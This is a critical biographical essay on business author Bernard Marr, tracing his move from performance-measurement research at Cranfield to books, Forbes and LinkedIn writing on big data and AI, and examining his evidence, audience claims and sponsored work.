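# Bernard Marr: From Performance Consultant to Technology Futurist

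## Who is Bernard Marr, and how did his career begin?

Bernard Marr is a German-born, UK-based business author, consultant and speaker who explains new technology, now mostly artificial intelligence, to managers. Many of them know him from his articles on the Forbes site, from LinkedIn or from one of his books (he counts 23). On his website, he describes himself as a futurist and one of the world's leading voices on AI. From the start of his career until about 2013, he worked mainly on how an organisation can tell whether it is doing well, first studying the question and then selling advice on it.

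People in the field call this performance management, which means setting an organisation's goals, measuring progress towards them and acting on the results. A key performance indicator, or KPI, is a measure chosen to show whether an organisation is achieving an important goal. It is easy to choose a bad one. Suppose a call centre wants satisfied customers. Its phone system already records the length of every call, so the manager makes average call time the KPI and rewards the agents who keep it low. Agents start hurrying people off the line, so average call time falls, but problems stay unsolved and the same customers ring back.

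Big data came into Marr's work later. Businesses in the 2010s used the term for very large, fast-growing and varied data, and for the methods of drawing conclusions from it. A call centre, for example, might search the recordings of every call, along with emails and complaints, to find out why people ring.

In *Managing and Measuring for Value*, a 2004 report from Cranfield School of Management, Marr and Neely described an "efficiency trap" in which call-centre managers take call duration as a sign of customer satisfaction when it only measures efficiency. They compared this to the stopwatch management of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who timed factory workers a century earlier. Their best evidence came from other researchers, who had tested 13 standard operating measures on data from 514 call centres. Only two measures (the share of problems solved on first contact and the share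 of callers who hang up while waiting) had a statistically significant link with caller satisfaction, and both links were weak.

For its part of the work, the Cranfield team interviewed senior managers at 12 well-regarded call centres. All 12 tracked talk time and queues, and four still judged success mainly by such figures. Two had stopped judging front-line staff by talk time. At an airline, agents had been spending their days explaining ticket prices to frustrated callers because the website advertised deals without enough detail. The airline rewrote the page, and the calls dropped off. Another centre rebuilt its measures around what customers wanted and reported that staff turnover fell from 40% to 8%.

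These accounts come from managers describing their own successes, at centres chosen because people already admired them, so they can't show that the new measures caused the improvement. The report also had corporate backing from the delivery company DHL, which sponsored the research, and Fujitsu, which printed and marketed the report. Its second half is a case study of Fujitsu's call centres that Marr wrote with Stephen Parry, a Fujitsu manager. Marr and Parry later published the same case in a journal article, *Performance management in call centers* (2004). According to the author note, Parry designed the method the article discusses.

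### From Hamburg to Cranfield

Marr was already several years into his research career by then. According to his website, he comes from near Hamburg and moved to Cambridge, where he studied business, engineering and information technology. The site doesn't name a university. His biography in the call centre report lists a master's degree in economics and the title "Dipl. Wirt.-Ing.", a German qualification that combines engineering with business, so part of his education was probably German.

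In *Bernard Marr on "Big Data"*, an interview for the Chartered Management Institute, a British professional body, Marr told Packer (2013) that he had worked in several companies and consulting organisations before joining Cambridge University as an academic. At Cambridge he held a research post at the Judge Institute of Management Studies, now Cambridge Judge Business School. In 1999 he moved to Cranfield, a business school north of London, as a research fellow in its Centre for Business Performance. Andy Neely, his co-author on the call centre report, chaired the centre and was a well-known figure in the field. Marr also became a visiting professor at the University of Basilicata in southern Italy, the home university of another frequent co-author, Giovanni (Gianni) Schiuma.

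A publication list from Cranfield University supports Marr's account of his academic output. It has more than thirty articles with his name on them from 2000 to 2007, most of them from 2003 and 2004. Some appeared in research journals and others in magazines for accountants and managers, and a few titles are listed twice.

Two subjects run through the list. One is performance measurement in general. In *Business performance measurement*, Marr and Schiuma (2003) used citation analysis, which counts how often researchers cite each work, to find out which ideas dominated the field. They found that the balanced scorecard did. Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced this method in 1992 to get managers to consider customers, internal processes, and learning and growth alongside financial measures. Despite its popularity, Marr and Schiuma urged researchers to test its theoretical foundation, and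 they complained that the field had no cohesive body of knowledge.

*Towards a definition of a business performance measurement system* (Franco-Santos, Kennerley and colleagues, 2007), a later paper by Marr and seven other Cranfield researchers, shows how bad the confusion was. It reviewed more than 300 documents on these systems and found 17 definitions, no two of which agreed on the precise characteristics. Some scholars defined the system as a set of metrics, while others included planning, budgets and pay.

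The second subject was intellectual capital, meaning the knowledge, skills and relationships that a company depends on but that mostly don't appear in its accounts. Marr, Schiuma and Neely used case studies in *Assessing strategic knowledge assets in e-business* to build a "Knowledge Assets Map" to help internet companies identify these assets. They later proposed KPIs for them in *Intellectual capital* (2004). *Why do firms measure their intellectual capital?* (Marr, Gray and Neely, 2003) reviewed the evidence on whether such measurement helps companies. It found that most research was still at the stage of building theories, and that researchers had fully tested very little of what they proposed.

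Marr's later writing for managers has much less of that caution, but his ties to software companies were there from the start. *Business performance management* (Marr, 2004) surveyed 780 chief executives and finance chiefs from the 5,000 largest organisations in the United States. Cranfield published the results jointly with Hyperion, which sold performance management software.

### One firm, two names

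According to Marr's website, he left academia in 2006 to establish Bernard Marr & Co. For years, though, his firm was called the Advanced Performance Institute. Marr signed *Performance anxiety* (2008), an article for the magazine Public Finance, as the Institute's chief executive and director of research. In the 2013 interview, he told Packer that his "entrepreneurial side" had lured him into starting the Institute, and he didn't mention any other company. A biography on the Law Society's *Bernard Marr* page, beside an article from August 2015, still lists him as the Institute's founder and CEO.

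According to the speaker agency Seoul Speakers, Bernard Marr & Co traded for some time as the Advanced Performance Institute, then took its founder's name after feedback from customers. So this looks like one business that changed its name, probably in the second half of 2015 or later, and whose website uses the new name for its whole history. Because the old name included "Institute", readers of its surveys in the years before the change could easily have mistaken the private consultancy for an academic body.

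The founding year is less certain. Seoul Speakers says Marr founded the firm "over 20 years ago", on an undated page that credits him with 18 books. He now counts 23, so the page must be some years old, which implies the firm started before 2006. A software vendor's profile, Attention's *Who is Bernard Marr, CEO at Bernard Marr & Co?* (2024), says he has run the firm since 2000. He was at Cranfield then, and was still a research fellow there in late 2004. He also consulted for companies during those years, and someone may later have counted that work as the start of the firm. A 2006 founding is more likely, since it fits the Cranfield publication list, which drops from a dozen entries in 2004 to one each in 2006 and 2007. A company registration would settle the matter, but none of these accounts cites one.

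### Ten principles and a survey

Marr's main message for managers in these years came from the Institute's best-known research, a survey of over 1,100 respondents in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia. *Ten steps to performance success* (Marr, 2013), an article for the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), reported the survey's main finding, that having a set of performance measures does not by itself improve performance. Marr wrote that performance often falls because people fixate on targets, cheat and lie.

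The Institute had set out to test ten principles of good practice: agreeing on aims, choosing indicators relevant to those aims, analysing the figures, using them to learn rather than to blame, winning support at every level, tying in budgeting and risk management, dropping outdated indicators, writing clear reports, getting suitable software, and giving staff time for the work. Organisations that followed the principles did better, according to Marr. Agreeing on aims had the largest effect of any single principle, and all ten together had a larger effect.

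Only 15% of respondents thought all their indicators were linked to strategy, and 92% thought many of them were neither relevant nor meaningful. Two thirds said they had too many indicators, and over half admitted that people in their organisation occasionally "fiddle" the data. Support for the system fell at lower levels of the hierarchy, from 55% of senior leaders who were clear advocates to 2% of front-line staff.

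The survey in the 2013 article was almost certainly not new and almost certainly did not cover ordinary companies, though an accountant reading it would have assumed both. Five years earlier, in *Performance anxiety*, Marr had described a survey of government and public sector bodies in the same four countries, with ten principles and several identical percentages (15, 92, 87 and 14). That article also reports that more than 70% of 336 UK participants admitted to occasional fabrication. Marr's book chapter *Learning from Current Performance Management Practices*, on the O'Reilly platform, also presents the research as a study of government and public sector organisations. For the accountants, he wrote only that the research was "in our view" equally relevant to government organisations and commercial companies, an opinion the survey can't support if no companies took part.

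According to the chapter, the Institute worked with the Chartered Institute of Public Finance and Accountancy on the project, and Actuate Corporation sponsored it. Actuate sold reporting and scorecard software. In the ICAEW article, which doesn't mention Actuate, Marr recommends specialised software and reports that 85% of its users found it helpful, compared with 28% of those who relied on spreadsheets.

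A deeper problem with the central claim is that respondents were describing their own organisations, and Marr explains in neither article how the Institute recruited them or measured performance. A well-run council may perform well and also have clear aims, without one causing the other. A one-off survey also can't measure a fall in performance, only people's impressions of one. The admissions of fiddling are easier to believe, since few managers would invent something so embarrassing about their own workplace. I think the survey is decent evidence that public bodies were gaming their numbers, but weak evidence that ten principles would stop them.

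### The case for big data

By 2013 Marr was adding analytics to this advice. *The secrets of measuring and managing business performance* (Marr, 2013) drew on a separate survey of more than 3,000 companies, again with Actuate. Marr sorted companies into seven levels, from those with hardly any data to those that use data to make predictions. He argued that KPIs show only how well a company is doing against its plan, while analytics uses wider and larger sets of data to find out what is happening, why and how. A phone company, for instance, can combine past patterns with social media data to predict which customers are about to leave.

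The survey was a natural next step for Marr as a measurement consultant, and it was convenient for his partner, Actuate. In a trade press report on the survey, *How Well Are Companies Measuring Business Performance?*, Roe pointed out that Actuate had a considerable interest in the subject. Roe reported that 61% of the companies still used office tools such as Excel or PowerPoint to report on and analyse performance, which is a large market for a software seller.

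Marr made the case for big data to a general audience of managers in October 2013, at the Chartered Management Institute's conference and in the accompanying interview with Packer. He called big data "one of the mega-buzzwords of our times" but argued that it deserved the attention, because people were generating more data than ever and new technology could extract insights from it. He told Packer that it was already helping organisations to understand their customers, make accurate predictions, foil terrorist attacks, decode DNA in minutes and "find the next cures for cancer". He gave no figures or named cases in the interview to support these claims.

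Marr had spent years telling managers that they collected too much data, and in the same interview he complained that most organisations gather it on "everything that walks and moves" and on very little that matters. Yet he was now telling them that more data would change all their lives. He reconciled the two positions by arguing that a company should first decide what it most needs to know and only then look for data, of whatever size, that could answer it. His model was Google, whose board, he reported, kept a list of about 35 strategic questions and wanted only data that answered them. The advice was sensible, but few of his readers had Google's analysts. In the Institute's earlier survey, 59% of respondents had doubted that their organisation could properly analyse the data it already had.

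Packer also asked what single change in the law would make managers' lives easier. Marr wanted "less legislation and more common sense".

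## What do his books teach, and how have their subjects changed?

Marr's books moved from performance measures to data around 2015, and from data to AI around 2019. His core advice has barely changed. He says a company should decide what it needs to know before it collects figures or buys technology. Wiley publishes his collections of company cases, and Kogan Page, a London business publisher, publishes his strategy guides.

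| Phase | Year | Book | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2006 | *Strategic Performance Management* | Butterworth-Heinemann (now Routledge) |
| | 2010 | *The Intelligent Company* | Wiley |
| | 2012 | *Key Performance Indicators* | Pearson |
| Data | 2015 | *Big Data* | Wiley |
| | 2016 | *Big Data in Practice* | Wiley |
| | 2017 | *Data Strategy* (new editions in 2021 and 2025) | Kogan Page |
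| | 2018 | *Data-Driven HR* | Kogan Page |
| AI and trends | 2019 | *Artificial Intelligence in Practice* | Wiley |
| | 2020 | *The Intelligence Revolution* | Kogan Page |
| | 2021 | *Business Trends in Practice* | Wiley |
| | 2022 | *Future Skills* | Wiley |
| | 2024 | *Generative AI in Practice* | Wiley |
| | 2025 | *AI Strategy* | Kogan Page |

### Maps before measures

*Strategic Performance Management* continued Marr's Cranfield work on knowledge, skills and relationships. He wanted managers to choose indicators only after drawing a "value creation map", a diagram that traces how a company's resources support the things it does well and, through them, what its customers get. In a favourable review, the business academic Mesa (2008) praised the maps as a large contribution. Mesa also liked Marr's insistence that indicators should help people learn rather than grade them. Marr called the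 opposite habit the "performance trap", in which people pursue the number instead of the purpose behind it, as when a call-centre manager rewards short calls.

The next two books were more practical. *The Intelligent Company* offered five steps to better decisions, and *Key Performance Indicators* described 75 measures that, according to its subtitle, every manager needs to know. That subtitle is hard to reconcile with the rest of his advice. A company that works out its own map should end up with a handful of measures, and Marr's survey had found that most organisations already had too many.

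### The trouble with "big data"

In the first chapter of his 2015 book *Big Data*, Marr called the term "big data" "too simplistic and potentially misleading" because it draws attention to the volume of data. He thought the real change was in what companies could do with data. Cheaper computing and better methods let them analyse emails, photos and voice recordings as well as the structured tables they had always kept.

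He went further in *Is big data just a fad?*, which the World Economic Forum republished. He wrote that people who called big data a fad were "half right", because the label overemphasises size and might well fall out of use. But he expected the practice to survive, as it had when companies stopped talking about "management information systems". In a Forbes article that Guess quoted for a data trade site, Marr admitted that he disliked the term even though he billed himself as a big data expert.

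His forecast held for his own books, because none of those in the table after 2016 has "big data" in its main title. But he did cite the size of data when it impressed people. *Big Data* puts Walmart's databases at an estimated 2.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), a figure from a white paper by SAS, which sells analytics software.

A better example for his argument is an unnamed telecoms client that wanted to stop customers leaving. In FM Magazine's *The SMART alternative to Big Data* (2015), Marr explained that the company had never looked at when its customers called, for how long, or whether they mostly made or received calls. One calling pattern was much more common among people who left, so the company could target similar customers with special offers. Marr credited ordinary call records, analysed "a little differently", for this finding. In the book, what seems to be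 the same client also used text messages and social media. He doesn't say in either version how many customers the company kept.

### The SMART model

Marr's alternative to chasing volume was a five-step method called SMART: start with strategy, measure metrics and data, apply analytics, report results, and transform the business. It is different from the SMART checklist many managers already know for setting goals (specific, measurable and so on). He was teaching the method before the book came out; Performance Magazine's *SMART Strategy execution* describes a talk he gave on it in Dubai in April 2014.

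Suppose a chain of 20 bakeries wants to use its data. Each shop bakes 500 loaves a day, 360 days a year, so the chain bakes 3.6 million loaves a year. A tenth go unsold, and at 50p each, those 360,000 loaves cost £180,000 to make. A software company has offered the chain a £100,000 system that combines loyalty cards, social media and weather forecasts.

Marr starts with strategy. He asks managers to fill in a "strategy board" with six panels: purpose, customers, finance, operations, resources, and competition and risk. The bakery's finance panel shows the cost of waste. Its customer panel shows that regulars expect to find bread in the late afternoon, so the chain can't simply bake less everywhere. Its managers need to find out which shops bake too much, and on which days.

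**Measure metrics and data.** To answer that, the chain needs its till records and daily counts of unsold loaves, which it already has, and past weather records, which are free. Marr recommends beginning with internal, structured data because it is usually cheaper to analyse. He tells companies to build the smallest database that will do the job, so the chain does not need the £100,000 system yet.

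**Apply analytics.** An analyst finds that half the waste, 180,000 loaves a year, comes from eight shops on about 120 rainy days. These shops depend on passers-by, who stay at home when it's wet. On an average rainy day, each shop throws away about 188 loaves.

**Report results.** Marr complains that data scientists put their findings in 50-page reports that no executive has time to read. He prefers a single page with a graphic. The bakery's managers get one chart comparing the number of unsold loaves on wet and dry days.

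**Transform the business.** Each of the eight shops now bakes 150 fewer loaves when rain is forecast. Over 120 such days a year, that is 144,000 fewer loaves, which saves £72,000.

The saving assumes that the forecasts are right. If a day forecast as wet turns out dry, the shops will sell out early. At a price of £2, every missed sale loses £1.50 of profit, three times the cost of a wasted loaf. The sensible next step would be to try the rule in four of the eight shops for a few months and compare them with the other four. SMART has no separate step for such a trial, and Marr's article goes straight from the insight to the transformation.

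A test matters because many of his examples are correlations. In *Drive your company forward with Big Data* (2015), an article for the Chartered Management Institute, Marr reported that employees who switch to a browser such as Firefox or Chrome outperform those who keep the default one. He called the finding remarkable. If it is true, the most likely reason is that people who bother to change their browser also take the initiative in other ways, in which case a company would gain nothing by installing Firefox on every computer.

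### Fifty companies, one template

Marr's other format is the collection of short company cases. *Big Data in Practice* has 45 cases, and the later *Artificial Intelligence in Practice* (Marr and Ward, 2019) has 50. Matt Ward, the co-author, has a background in investigative journalism and was the research lead at Marr's firm.

*Artificial Intelligence in Practice* covers 50 companies. Ten are "trailblazers" such as Google, Amazon and Alibaba, and their chapters go product by product. The other 40 chapters cover nearly identical topics, starting with the problem AI is helping to solve, then how the company uses it, the technology and data it needed, the results, and finally the challenges and lessons. A manager can find the chapter on a similar company and read it in ten minutes. The order of topics follows Marr's usual advice, which puts the problem before the technology.

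The chapter on the consumer goods company Unilever shows where such facts come from. According to its opening, which is on the O'Reilly platform as *Unilever*, the company had four to six months to choose 800 hires from 250,000 applicants to its future leaders programme. The same numbers appear in a customer story by HireVue, which supplied Unilever's video interview software, so they probably came from Unilever or HireVue. But HireVue gives four to six months as the time the old, slow process took, whereas in the book it is a deadline.

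*The Amazing Ways How Unilever Uses Artificial Intelligence To Recruit & Train* (Marr, 2021) describes the company's hiring process at greater length. Applicants first play online games that test their reasoning and appetite for risk, and software from Pymetrics compares their profiles with those of successful employees. They then record a video interview of around 30 minutes, which an algorithm scores using their words and body language. About 3,500 people then spend a day with managers and recruiters, and about 800 get an offer.

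Marr's named source is Leena Nair, then Unilever's head of human resources. She told him that the system had cut about 70,000 hours of interviewing and assessment and that every applicant receives a couple of pages of feedback. These first-hand details are useful, but he quotes no rejected applicant, outside researcher or critic, and he reports no failures. He also doesn't mention the risk that an algorithm that looks for people like past successes could repeat past prejudices. HireVue reported that Unilever hired its most diverse class to date, which would be evidence against that risk if it came from an independent source, but HireVue sells the system.

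The article first appeared on Forbes in December 2018. Low (2018), in *The Ways Unilever Uses AI To Recruit and Train Employees*, a blog post that excerpted it, immediately noticed that it didn't report whether people chosen this way do better at the job than people chosen by older methods. The hours saved don't show this, because a company could save even more hours by choosing candidates at random.

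The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. In January 2021, HireVue announced that it would stop using facial analysis and said the technology "wasn't worth the concern" (EPIC, 2021). *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reports that the company had already dropped the feature in March 2020, after its own research showed that language analysis had become better at prediction. The version of Marr's article on his website, dated 2 July 2021, still describes body-language analysis as part of the process and doesn't mention the change.

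The focus on "successful companies" in the books' titles creates a wider problem. A reader who sees only successful companies using AI can't tell whether AI helped make them successful, or how many other companies tried the same thing and gave up. A chapter on one abandoned project would have taught managers more than a fiftieth success. Marr kept this approach in *Generative AI in Practice*, whose subtitle refers to more than 100 "amazing ways" generative AI is changing business and society.

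### Three editions of *Data Strategy*

Successive editions of *Data Strategy* show how Marr updates a book. The subtitle of the first edition, published in 2017, was about profiting from "big data, analytics and the Internet of Things" (everyday objects with sensors and an internet connection). By the third edition, it was about using "data and artificial intelligence" to transform a business.

The structure of *Data Strategy* changed less. The second edition (Marr, 2021) has 272 pages and 16 chapters. Its later chapters cover turning data into insights, building the technology, developing staff skills and revisiting the strategy, and the last is called "Looking ahead". Chapter 16 of the third edition (2025) has the same title, and the book is 24 pages longer, at 296. According to a Swiss bookseller's description, the new material covers generative AI, quantum computing and synthetic data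 (artificial records that imitate real ones), with more on cybersecurity, regulation and ethics. Owners of the 2021 edition would get an update rather than a new method.

In the 2025 introduction, Marr says that people may see the spread of data as exciting or as a "terrifying Big Brother era", and that "both sides have a point". Oddly, he writes in the next sentence that business leaders "have little time for scepticism", though a manager deciding whether to buy an expensive system should make time for it.

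Marr was already impatient in 2015, when he warned that companies that wouldn't embrace "the SMART revolution" would be left behind. This is hard to reconcile with starting from the business question, since a company that asks the question honestly will sometimes find that it doesn't need the technology, like the bakery that needed a spreadsheet.

### *AI Strategy*

Kogan Page published *AI Strategy*, a 328-page guide for senior executives, in 2025. According to the publisher's page, the book shows them how to match AI to business goals and KPIs, win support from leaders, build skills and infrastructure, and measure the value they get. The closing chapter of *Artificial Intelligence in Practice* already covered much of this, advising readers to approach AI strategically, develop skills, secure the right data, update their systems and use AI ethically. The new book discusses these topics at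 much greater length and adds generative AI.

According to CIR Magazine's *AI Strategy, by Bernard Marr*, Marr opens by citing forecasts that AI will make the world economy over £11.6 trillion bigger by 2030 and raise GDP in local economies by 26%. Both figures match a 2017 forecast by PwC, an accounting firm that also sells advice on AI, but PwC gave them as upper limits ("up to" $15.7 trillion and "up to" 26%). This version presents the global figure as a minimum. Marr also writes that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide and perhaps 60% in advanced economies, and adds that some will change and new ones will emerge. He then points out that a third of UK managers have never used AI and asks how they can imagine what to do with it.

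*AI Strategy* gives governance and risk more attention than Marr's earlier AI books. In his 2019 book, ethics was one heading in the final chapter. The publisher of *AI Strategy* lists responsible AI and risk governance among its main themes and says readers will learn to anticipate ethical, legal and reputational problems "before they emerge". Governance here mostly means a company's own arrangements, such as who approves a system, who checks it and who answers for it when something goes wrong. This advice would have been useful in the Unilever case. An executive who followed it would have asked the supplier, before signing, for evidence that facial expressions predict anything about job performance, and would have asked what happens if a rejected applicant complains.

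Legal and reputational risks threaten the company, but a system can harm applicants or customers for years without creating either risk. Marr sometimes looks beyond the company. getAbstract's *AI Strategy*, a summary for subscribers, reports that he calls AI a "double-edged sword" that can help or harm society, and that he wants people to use it more deliberately. It also reports his view that generative AI imitates human intelligence without understanding what it produces, and that AI able to reason and innovate like a human was still out of reach.

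### Reviews and awards

Marr's books have received few serious reviews, considering how many he has written. Mesa's review is one of the few by an academic, and it is almost entirely positive. A Thai business journal reviewed *Artificial Intelligence in Practice* in 2020. Most of the rest are short notices in trade magazines and on blogs. The CIR Magazine reviewer mainly describes *AI Strategy* and agrees with it. Smart Data Collective, which also ran Marr's own articles, praised *Big Data* and retold the telecoms story.

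The most useful criticism comes from getAbstract, which sells book summaries and rates each title. It gave *Big Data in Practice* a 7 and called it "nearly hype-free", but complained about Marr's grammar and the "seemingly random" order of the chapters. It recommended the cases to business leaders and warned that experienced data scientists might find them basic. *AI Strategy* also got a 7. None of these reviewers checked a case against an outside source or asked whether companies that followed the SMART model did better than those that didn't.

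The books' many endorsements are of little use to a buyer. *Big Data* opens with 18, at least seven of them from people at companies that sold data products, including Oracle, SAP and IBM. Executives at DHL and Fujitsu, the two companies that had backed Marr's call centre report, endorsed *Strategic Performance Management*.

Marr's publishers and agents also advertise awards for his books. Kogan Page described the first edition of *Data Strategy* as a "bronze runner up" in the business technology category of the 2018 Axiom Awards. A speakers' bureau says that *Business Trends in Practice* "won the 2022 Business Book Award" but names no category, so it is unclear whether this was the overall prize. Both claims come from companies that sell his books or talks, not from the award organisers.

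## How did he build his audience, and what does his business sell?

Marr built his audience with short, free articles on LinkedIn, Forbes and other sites. His firm now charges technology companies for access to that audience, and it also sells talks, advice and training. Some of its customers make the products he writes about.

### Big data and job interviews

By 2015, Marr was a LinkedIn "Influencer", a title the site gave to about 500 prominent people in the mid-2010s. People could become Influencers only by invitation, according to City AM's *Who to follow on LinkedIn in 2015*. LinkedIn used their posts to fill topic channels, one of which had nearly 10 million followers.

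He wrote mainly about data, but his most successful posts were about working life. His most popular post of 2015, according to Nieves's *The Top 10 LinkedIn Influencers You Should Be Following*, was "The One Interview Question Most People Are Not Prepared For!" The question was "Tell me something no one else knows about you." In 2017, "Why great employees quit" received almost 26,000 likes and more than 9,000 reshares (LinkedIn, 2017).

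The World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, republished many of these posts. Its list of his articles includes 14 from 2 to 18 February 2015, slightly more than one per working day. Eight were about data, including one on the brontobyte (a very large unit of data). The other six gave career and management advice, such as "10 toxic words you must not say in a job interview". Two more pages list older pieces, so the arrangement probably began in 2014.

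Marr came first in KDnuggets' *Top 16 Active Big Data, Data Science Leaders on LinkedIn* (2016), with 801,000 LinkedIn followers as of 23 September 2016. DJ Patil, then the White House's chief data scientist, had 306,000, and Tom Davenport, a professor who had written or co-written 15 books, had 88,000. All three wrote for people interested in data, but Marr also wrote for people preparing for job interviews, which probably explains part of the gap.

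### The Forbes column

A Forbes contributor is an outside writer who publishes under their own name on the Forbes site. Marr was one by September 2016, when KDnuggets mentioned that he wrote for Forbes. He may have started earlier, but his biographies don't give a date. His Forbes author page lists him as a "Contributor" under "Enterprise Tech".

Forbes launched its contributor network in 2010 under Lewis DVorkin, its chief product officer. DVorkin described the selection process in *The Forbes digital content model and power of the long-tail*, an article on Journalism.co.uk. Applicants sent examples of their work, résumés and references, and Forbes turned down nine in ten. Accepted contributors could publish without an editor reading their articles first. According to Poynter (2012), an American journalism institute, a producer looked more carefully only if a piece became popular or reached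 the home page. Contributors had to stick to an agreed subject and disclose any conflicts of interest to Forbes in writing.

Forbes paid some of its contributors according to readership, and a return visit in the same month earned ten times as much as a first visit. If a first visit earned one cent, 10,000 people who came once would earn a writer $100, while 1,000 people who came twice in a month would earn $110. DVorkin wouldn't disclose the real rates, but the formula favoured writers with a loyal following.

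Many contributors wrote for the exposure instead. Josh Steimle, who ran a struggling marketing agency, began writing for Forbes in 2013. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Will efforts at reinvention improve contributor networks?* (2018), he estimated that his first post eventually led to $3 million in revenue. He wrote 164 articles in three years and heard from his editor about six times. Event organisers kept introducing him as a Forbes writer, even though he repeatedly corrected them.

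Forbes tightened the system in 2018. It put all 1,500 contributors on paid contracts worth at least $250 a month and promised to cut the weakest 10% every year, according to MediaPost's *Forbes Changes Contributor Network Status, Pays All Writers*. Five contributors had earned more than $200,000 in 2017. Marr's pay from Forbes is not public.

By 2023 the network had at least 2,000 contributors, compared with around 200 people in the newsroom. Forbes had set up a desk to review contributors' work, but staff journalists told CJR's *Big Business* (2023) that it wasn't enough. Brooker (2025) reported in *Forbes cuts dozens of contributing writers* that Forbes ended dozens of contracts in December 2025 and told the remaining contributors to write at least two articles a month. In an undated job advert, *Associate Editor, Contributors*, Forbes sought someone to assign and edit contributors' guides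 and explainers, so it evidently intends to edit at least some articles properly.

*An analysis of what's wrong with Forbes.com* (Roush, 2022) quotes Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, who thought the old system had made Forbes "the easiest brand-name way to push out B.S." That is too harsh to apply to every contributor, but a Forbes byline, especially on an older article, is better evidence that Forbes approved of the writer than that anybody checked the article.

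### The LinkedIn rankings

For about ten years, Marr's biographies have mentioned that LinkedIn ranked him among the world's top five business influencers, without giving the year. The source is almost certainly LinkedIn's list of its top ten Influencers of 2015, which Nieves reproduces. Marr came fifth, behind Bill Gates, Richard Branson, the economist Mohamed El-Erian and the entrepreneur James Altucher. GeekWire reported the same top three. KDnuggets was repeating the "top 5" claim by September 2016, before LinkedIn published its next list. Marr isn't on that list, which appears in Media Marketing's *LinkedIn Names Top Influencers of 2016* (2016).

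LinkedIn (2015) chose its 2015 list using a formula and its editors' judgement. The formula measured how much readers engaged with a writer's posts, above all through comments, and how many followers the writer gained by publishing. It also counted how often LinkedIn's staff had featured the writer, so the editors' earlier choices affected the result. LinkedIn considered only people who wrote in English, and it chose this top ten from the 500 or so Influencers it had invited.

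Placing fifth among those people was an achievement, but it was one website's ranking for one year, and it measured popularity rather than accuracy. Marr still cites it without a date.

The second claim, that LinkedIn named him "No 1 influencer in the UK", is harder to trace. It can't come from the 2015 list, where Branson, who is also British, ranked above him. It can't come from 2016 or 2017 either, since Netimperative (2017) reported that Branson topped the UK list in both years. Marr was fourth in 2017, behind Branson, the investor James Caan and Unilever's chief executive, Paul Polman.

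That leaves 2018 as the most likely year. Unruly's *Sarah Wood makes the LinkedIn Top Voices 2018 list* (2018) includes Marr among the ten UK Influencers on that year's list. Unruly, an advertising company, names him first among the other winners but gives no ranks, so this doesn't confirm the claim. The claim appears on his instructor page at Udemy, an online course site, and on an older version of his sales page, but not in his current biography.

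### How large is the audience?

Several of the counts below come from undated pages, but most of those pages give the number of books Marr had written, so they can be put in chronological order.

| Date | LinkedIn followers | Total audience claimed | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 801,000 | – | KDnuggets |
| Undated (16 books) | 1.3 million | – | AI directory profile |
| Undated (18 books) | 1.45 million | – | Seoul Speakers |
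| Undated (20 books) | 1.46 million | 2 million followers and 1 million newsletter subscribers | Bernard Marr, older sales page |
| Undated, later | 1.5 million | 4.5 million | Bernard Marr, newer sales page |
| Undated (23 books) | – | More than 5 million | Bernard Marr, biography |

His LinkedIn following grew quickly at first and then almost stopped. Most of the later growth came from YouTube and his newsletter. Between the two sales pages, his YouTube subscribers rose from 37,000 to over a million, and his newsletter subscriptions rose from about 1.1 million to 1.9 million.

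These totals can include the same person more than once. The 1.9 million newsletter subscribers in Bernard Marr's *Amplify Your Message Through a Leading Tech & Business Voice*, the newer sales page, are the sum of four lists: three LinkedIn newsletters with 825,000, 618,000 and 354,000 subscribers, and an email newsletter with 130,000. Someone who subscribes to all four is counted four times, or six times if they also follow Marr on LinkedIn and YouTube.

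The figures on that page add up to about 4.7 million, but Marr doesn't say how much the audiences overlap. The number of separate accounts is therefore between 1.5 million, the size of his largest audience (LinkedIn), and 4.7 million. The older page claims "over 2 million followers", but its platform figures add up to only about 1.8 million.

A company paying to reach managers would learn more from how many people read each piece. On the older page, Marr wrote that his LinkedIn articles typically got between 30,000 and 100,000 reads, or roughly 2% to 7% of his LinkedIn followers. His livestreams drew 5,000 to 25,000 live views on the site. These figures are his own, and a read or view may last only a few seconds. By these figures, his audience is still large for business writing, but much smaller than five million.

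Marr promises sponsors an audience of "business and technology decision-makers". Many of his followers may well fit that description, but he publishes no breakdown by job, and some presumably follow him for his interview tips.

### Talks, advice and influencer services

Seoul Speakers calls Bernard Marr & Co an "independent think tank and consulting organisation" and lists its services as "consulting, training, speaking, writing and influencer services". Influencer services use his name and audience to promote a company's message, which seems inconsistent with being an independent think tank.

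Keynote speeches are the most conventional part of the business. Marr has spoken in more than 30 countries, according to his website, and his corporate hosts include Amazon, Google, IBM, Oracle, Microsoft, Intel, Adobe and Dell. At one stage he gave several virtual talks a week from a home studio. For public events, he also offers a "positive social boost", meaning he posts about the conference or company to his followers.

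He also advises boards and executive teams. His client list includes the Bank of England, the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO, HSBC and Toyota. An older biography on HuffPost has many of the same names, along with Fujitsu, which helped with his call-centre research in 2004. Neither list includes dates or descriptions of the work, so readers can't tell whether he advised a client's board for a year or gave a single afternoon's talk.

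Seoul Speakers says Marr has taught at Oxford University, Warwick Business School and the Irish Management Institute, among others. Udemy sells his training courses online. Companies can also order sponsored copies of his books with their logo on the cover, a foreword, a case study about one of their customers or a whole chapter of their own. There is no evidence that companies paid to appear in the ordinary editions.

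The influencer services cover most of what Marr publishes on his own channels. A company can commission a LinkedIn article, which he also sends to his newsletter subscribers and puts on his website. It can pay for a video interview with one of its executives, a poll, a white paper, coverage of its conference or a banner on his site. On the older sales page, Bernard Marr gave examples:

- An "IBM-sponsored" poll got over 150,000 views and 4,500 responses, and one with Oracle did about as well.
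- A livestream with Microsoft attracted over 25,000 live views and 1,000 comments.
- Iron Mountain, which stores companies' records, and MRH Analytics worked with him on long-form material designed to collect email addresses from potential customers.
- Microsoft, IBM, Cloudera and Oracle partnered with him on articles.

Vendors describe their relationship with Marr in different ways. The software company Acquia lists him on its site as "Influencer/Author", while a data-storage company's blog lists him only as an author.

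### Writing about companies that pay

Marr's partners are free to hire him, and he names them on a page for potential sponsors. Readers of his articles are less likely to see that page. It also doesn't show how he labelled each article, poll or video, so it isn't enough to judge whether his disclosure was adequate.

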